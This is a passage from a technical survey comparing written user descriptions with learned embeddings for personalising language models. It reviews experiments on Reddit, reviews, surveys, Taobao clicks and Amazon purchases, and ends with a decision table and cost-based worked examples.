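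| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Vector | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Prompt from the search | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 |

A model that answered at random would also score 50%, so these results don't show that the model had become more honest. The sycophantic answer was often labeled A, and some of the prompts found by the search apparently worked because they contained the letter B, which made the model more likely to choose B.

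Most of the strongest prompts were also unreadable. One of the more fluent ones for sycophancy was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," whose purpose isn't clear from its wording. Starting the search from an ordinary sentence helped. The sycophancy rate was 72.3% with "I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation" and 54.2% with the text the search produced from it, which contained "I will provide an accurate and detailed".

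The search requires access to the model's activations, but it produces a text prompt, which an operator could paste into a service that accepts only text. Saini and colleagues haven't tested whether a prompt found with one model works in another.

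## Choosing between a description and a learned embedding

Several experiments compare text with learned embeddings directly, but few of the comparisons are fair. Researchers usually train the embedding on thousands of examples of the task and give the text to a model that has not been trained on that task. The embedding may also summarise hundreds of a person's past choices while the prompt contains five. A difference in scores can come from the unequal training or information, so it is weak evidence about whether to use text or an embedding.

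### Text and vectors with equal training

Boyd, Puri and colleagues (2020), in *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling*, came close to a fair test. They trained GPT-2-style models on 10.3 million Reddit conversations to write a particular user's next comment. The model also received up to eight other comments by that user, about half of them with the comment that the user was answering. Three designs used the same comments in different ways:

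- as ordinary text in front of the conversation
- through a separate encoder, whose full output the reply-writing network could attend to
- through a separate encoder that squeezed them into a single vector

All three designs trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

| Design | Perplexity, similar total size | Perplexity, equal reply-writing network |
|---|---|---|
| Comments as text | 19.10 | 19.10 |
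| Encoder, full output | 22.09 | 19.89 |
| Encoder, single vector | 22.43 | 20.49 |

At similar total size, the text model beat the single-vector model by 3.33 points. Compressing the comments into one vector accounted for only 0.34 points of that gap, since the encoder without a bottleneck did almost as badly. Most of the gap seems to come from dividing the parameters between two networks, which left a smaller one to write the reply. When the reply-writing networks were equally large, the text model led by 1.39 points, although the vector model then had twice as many parameters in total.

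Among pretrained models, including the comments lowered perplexity by only 0.47, from 19.39 to 18.92. Pretraining had improved the text model by just 0.18, so a model without comments might have scored about 19.6 in the first experiment. If so, both encoder designs did worse than a model with no information about the user, and something other than lost information hurt their performance. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that a vector can't hold the information in eight comments.

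The comments made little difference to human raters, who judged that the model with comments matched the user's style better in 41% of cases and the model without them in 39%. Increasing model size from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters mattered far more, lowering perplexity from 23.14 to 13.24.

These comments are examples of a person's writing, not a description of the person. So the experiment supports keeping someone's messages as text when they fit in the prompt, but it doesn't test whether a written summary would work as well.

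### Why a meaningless string can work

Text can also serve as a label that carries no information. *UserIdentifier* (Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2021) used such labels to predict a person's rating from their review. "That is just great!" might be praise from one reviewer and sarcasm from another.

The researchers gave each user a string of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, in the style of "anka Sau", and put it in front of every review by that user in both training and testing. They trained all the weights of RoBERTa, a small language model, on all users' reviews together.

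The experiments compared this method with UserAdapter, which trains a general model, freezes it, and then fits a separate prefix vector to each user's reviews. They also included random strings whose tokens had a separate embedding table from ordinary text.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 45.1% | 68.3% |
| UserAdapter | 46.2% | 70.2% |
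| Random string, separately trained embeddings | 48.9% | 70.6% |
| Random string, the model's own embeddings | 52.5% | 71.3% |

At the start of training, the string carries no information about the user. But it is the only thing that appears in all of this user's reviews and in nobody else's, so as training corrects the model's errors on those reviews, the weights come to link the string with the user's habits, such as giving high marks to films they find only tolerable. All the information the model has about the user is stored in the weights, and the string only retrieves it.

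A string that identifies a user needs to be easy to tell from the others. Two random strings of ten digits match in one position on average. With ten-token strings drawn from a vocabulary of 47,400, only about one pair in 4,700 matches in any position. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why random digits scored 47.4% on IMDB, but it can't be the whole explanation, because numbering the users 1, 2, 3 and so on also produces overlaps and scored 50.1%.

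So the success of random strings is not evidence for descriptions. A random string is in effect a user embedding with fixed values, and like other user embeddings, it doesn't help with users who weren't in the training data. On IMDB reviews by such users, the model scored 50.4% when tested without a string, compared with 50.9% for a model trained without strings. The result is also not strong evidence against per-user vectors, because UserAdapter could adjust only one vector for each user, while the random-string method trained the whole model.

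Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared real descriptions with identifiers under the same training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individuals had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The model received each text either alone or preceded by the person's ID number, a line giving their race, age, gender and education, or both.

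For people in the training data, the demographic line helped somewhat and the ID number helped much more. Adding the demographic line to the ID number made no real difference. Neither helped for people outside the training data.

The demographic description improved predictions only for people in the training data, which is odd because demographic patterns should carry over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore looked separately at people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The description improved predictions substantially for them, but not consistently for people with a common combination. The model had apparently learned to use the description as an ID. If only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as "anka Sau" would.

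Anyone who trains a model on descriptions should therefore test it on people it has never seen. Four demographic traits are a sparse description, however, and Hu and Collier found that they explain little of how people rate texts. A line about someone's sense of humour might generalise better to new people. ID numbers don't always have the advantage, either. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which ID numbers lowered accuracy and demographics raised it.

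### Untrained text against trained embeddings

Embeddings had a much larger advantage in an experiment by Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*. They applied a two-stage method to OpinionQA, a dataset of answers by 18,339 Americans to 1,476 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as guns, religion and the economy.

1. Give each person i a list of 16 numbers, uᵢ, and each question j another, qⱼ. Adjust both until uᵢ·qⱼ is close to the person's answer on a scale from 0 to 1.
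2. Train a small network to turn a person's 16 numbers into a prefix for a frozen language model, so that the model gives that person's answers.

The first stage is collaborative filtering, which many recommendation systems use. As with the Speaker Model's vectors, people who answer alike get similar numbers.

The text prompts gave the model either 13 demographic traits or the person's answers to the five most similar questions. Prompting with past opinions comes from *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023). The table shows how often each model predicted a person's answer correctly. An average embedding is the mean of the embeddings of everyone in the same group.

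| What the model received | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-J 6B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 32.5% | 26.5% | 36.1% |
| Demographic description | 33.4% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| Five past answers as text | 33.8% | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Trained prefix, average for the person's race | 53.0% | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained prefix, average for the person's party | 55.2% | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Trained prefix, individual embedding | 60.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% |

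In GPT-Neo, the individual embedding beat the demographic description by 26.6 points. But the embedding was a prefix trained on the survey's answers, while the description was given to a small, old model that had not been trained on the task, and the description barely affected that model's output.

With only the average embedding for the person's party, the trained prefix reached 55.2%. The demographic description also named the party, along with 12 other traits, so about four fifths of the gap (21.8 of 26.6 points) required no information about the person that the description lacked. Even the average embedding for the person's race gave 53.0%. Most of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer survey questions at all, including which kinds of answer are common. A model trained with descriptions in its prompt could learn the same things.

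The individual embedding was still 4.8 points more accurate than the party average. Both used the same trained network, so this part of the comparison is fair. Grouping people by their opinions captured most of that gain. Accuracy was 58.7% with 50 groups based on similar answers, compared with 55.9% with 96 combinations of religion and party.

For each person outside the training data, Li and colleagues kept the questions' numbers fixed and fitted only that person's 16 numbers to their available answers.

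| Known answers | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|
| None (demographic description) | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 53.3% | 55.1% |
| 50 | 56.2% | 57.7% |
| 100 | 57.7% | 58.8% |

A single answer beat the untrained text, but that is a weak baseline. It took between 20 and 50 answers to match the party average's accuracy for people in the training data. One answer can't determine 16 numbers, so with little data it would probably be better to start from a group average and adjust it with each new answer.

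Choosing the past answers more carefully would also strengthen the text baseline. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) prompts commercial models with 15 personal characteristics and the person's answers to the ten questions that correlate most strongly with the new one.

Cho and Cheong's comparison has the same imbalance: their trained vectors were compared with summaries and sample posts given to an untrained model. Their result also depends on the encoder used to classify personality from the answers. Their main classifier used the same writing-style encoder that the method uses to predict each person's vector. With RoBERTa instead, the AUC of the refined vectors on everyday questions fell from 0.754 to 0.686, while a prompt stating the person's predicted traits scored 0.642. Without refinement, the vectors scored 0.597, below all three kinds of text prompt. With a third encoder, the refined vectors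 were again far ahead, at 0.792 to 0.630.

### Histories too long for a prompt

Embeddings should be most useful when a person's history is too long to include as text. *UQABench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with click histories from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. An encoder read up to 512 clicks and produced one vector, which a trained adapter passed to Qwen2.5-3B. For comparison, the same model instead read 20 or 50 clicks as text. In both cases, the model answered questions about what the user had clicked on, would click on next and was interested in.

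| Input | Average tokens | Past clicks | Next click | Interests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clicks as text | 1,171 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 50 clicks as text | 2,498 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 84.3 | 59.3 |
| Up to 512 clicks as a vector | 133 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 68.7 | 53.9 |

The vector did about as well as 20 clicks of text and used about a ninth of the tokens, nearly all of which were the question itself. But it encoded far more history. When the researchers limited the encoder to 64 clicks, its overall score fell to 43.4, about 16 points below the score for 50 clicks of text.

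The standard encoder had about 25 million parameters. A larger one, with 1.2 billion, reversed the result and scored 64.9, the best in the study. An operator can run the encoder in advance, so a larger one needn't slow replies.

The text scores look suspiciously low. Some questions ask for the last few items the user clicked on, or their brands. A prompt with 50 clicks should contain many of these answers, yet the model got only 44% of such questions right. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning for the embeddings but not for the text prompts. A larger language model, or one trained on the same questions, would probably do much better with text.

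Text and vectors can also work together. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, had a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write product reviews as particular Amazon customers. For each past review it retrieves, their system computes one vector for the review and another for how it differs from other people's reviews of the same product:

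difference = average of (this customer's review vector − another customer's review vector)

If everyone complains about a film's length and this customer complains about the sound, the difference should mostly reflect the sound. A small trained network compresses both vectors and passes them to the language model. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure overlap with the customer's actual review.

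| Input | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the customer | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
| Past reviews as text, no training | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Written comparison with other customers, no training | 0.246 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Trained vectors | 0.223 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Trained vectors and past reviews as text | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

Adding the text of past reviews to the trained vectors raised the score on books by 0.093. Both versions trained the same components, so the vectors evidently lack much of what the text contains. Showing that the vectors also contain something the text lacks would require a model trained with the text alone, which Qiu and colleagues don't include in their main comparisons. Without one, part of the combined system's lead could come from practice at writing Amazon reviews rather than from the vectors.

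### Training a written profile against an embedding model

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes BLUE, a method that keeps the user's profile in words but uses an embedding model to evaluate it. Like PLUS, BLUE trains the model that writes the profile.

1. A small language model, Gemma 3 1B, reads a customer's history and writes several alternative profiles.
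2. A frozen embedding model turns each profile into a vector, once on its own and once together with the customer's last ten purchases.
3. The profile earns more reward the closer these vectors are to the vector of the product that the customer chose next, and the further they are from other products. It also earns more if that product is closer to this customer than to other customers.
4. The profile earns an extra point if Gemma, with only the profile to go on, picks the next product from a multiple-choice list.
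5. Training makes profiles with above-average rewards for that customer more probable.

The comparison with other customers should discourage generic statements such as "values quality", which would bring every customer equally close to the product.

Tan and colleagues trained BLUE only on clothing purchases and then tested it on other kinds of data. The frozen embedding model ranked the true next item among 99 random ones. The table shows how often the true item came in the top ten, which would happen 10% of the time by guessing.

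| Input to the embedding model | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Places on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 17.5% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Profile, no training | 20.6% | 39.8% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| BLUE profile | 26.6% | 46.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| BLUE profile and last ten items | 30.6% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 37.6% | 43.6% |

The trained profile beat the untrained one on all five datasets, including four it was not trained on. It also beat the full history, probably because a general-purpose embedding model handles long lists of products poorly.

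Recommenders that learn directly from purchase sequences are harder for BLUE to beat. After training on clothing, the best of them ranked the right item in the top ten 52.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% for BLUE, even though BLUE's embedding model had also trained on clothing. When the same systems were tested on books without further training, BLUE led by 50.0% to 37.1%. With separate training for each dataset, the best recommender averaged 57.9% and BLUE 52.4%, although BLUE was very slightly ahead on a measure that gives more credit for ranking the right item higher. Learned embeddings therefore seem better when there is plenty of data from the same domain, while written profiles seem to transfer better to a new one.

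A profile also loses detail. When a larger Gemma model predicted how many stars a customer would give an item of clothing, its average error was 1.60 stars with the BLUE profile and 1.05 with the full history. A short summary may not record how harshly someone rates. With both the profile and the last ten purchases, the error was 1.02.

The embedding reward and the multiple-choice reward had different effects, though neither measures whether a profile is true. Removing the embedding reward lowered the top-ten rate for books from 51.6% to 41.2%. Removing the multiple-choice reward hardly changed the rankings but made the profiles less useful to a language model, whose accuracy at choosing the next item of clothing fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

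### A decision table

Practical conditions often settle the choice before accuracy does.

| Consideration | Favours a description | Favours a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Data per person | A few known facts, or fewer than about 20 records | Dozens or hundreds of records of the behaviour to predict |
| Number of people | One person, or a small group | Thousands of people whose data can train a shared model |
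| Access to weights | The model is a service that accepts only text | The operator can train the model or feed it vectors |
| Cost per call | A short profile, or modest traffic | Histories of thousands of tokens, or billions of calls |
| Need to read or edit | Someone has to check the facts or correct them quickly | Nobody has to read the result, and retraining is acceptable |
| Privacy | The person should be able to see what the system holds about them | Staff shouldn't be able to read the details at a glance |

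Lack of access to weights or a need to edit can each rule out an embedding, while the other conditions are matters of degree. The figure of 20 records comes from one set of survey questions, so it is only a rough guide. Neither option protects privacy by default, and anyone who learns a user's random identifier can query the model as that user. Cho and Cheong say that nobody should deploy a vector of a real person without that person's consent, and the same should apply to a description detailed enough to impersonate someone.

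An operator can also use both, with text for facts that have to be right and a vector for habits that are hard to put into words.

### Two worked choices

The woman in London wants a chatbot to answer enquiries about her advertising work as she would. She can supply the facts and about 40 old messages, and the chatbot will run on a commercial service that accepts only text.

The service doesn't allow an embedding, but a description would be the better choice anyway, because forty messages is little data for learning a vector and there are no similar speakers whose data could supplement it.

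A 300-word profile is about 400 tokens, at the usual three words to four tokens. The model reads it on every call, so a million calls use 400 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, this costs $400, or 0.04 cents per call. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has recently processed, the cost could fall to about $40. She will probably never have a million enquiries, so she has no reason to shorten the profile to save money. She might still shorten it to stop the model from mentioning irrelevant facts.

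A film-streaming company has hundreds of viewing records for each of five million customers. It runs an open-weight model on its own machines, calls it a billion times a year, and wants to rank films and explain its suggestions.

At the same assumed price, including a 300-word profile in every call would cost $400,000 a year. Including fifty viewings as text would cost $2.5 million, assuming they take 2,500 tokens, as 50 Taobao clicks did. A vector that takes up 24 positions, like Cho and Cheong's, would cost $24,000. Storing 128 four-byte numbers per customer would take only about 2.6 gigabytes in total.

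The company should therefore rank films with embeddings. Refining each vector for 30 seconds, as Cho and Cheong did, would take about 42,000 hours on one graphics card. It therefore makes sense to use an encoder's prediction for most customers and refine only where a test shows a benefit. New customers can start with the average vector of a group and switch to their own vector after a few dozen viewings.

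The explanations need text, so the company could write a profile when a customer first asks why a film appeared, and let the customer correct it. If someone deletes "enjoys horror films" but the ranking still relies on the old vector, the system will keep recommending horror films. The company therefore has to run the corrected profile through an embedding model and use the result in the ranking, as BLUE does with its profiles.

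Before committing to vectors, the company should train a text version on the same viewing records and compare the two on customers neither has seen. It should also test the vectors by ranking films for each customer with another customer's vector. If those rankings are just as accurate, a single list of popular films would be cheaper.
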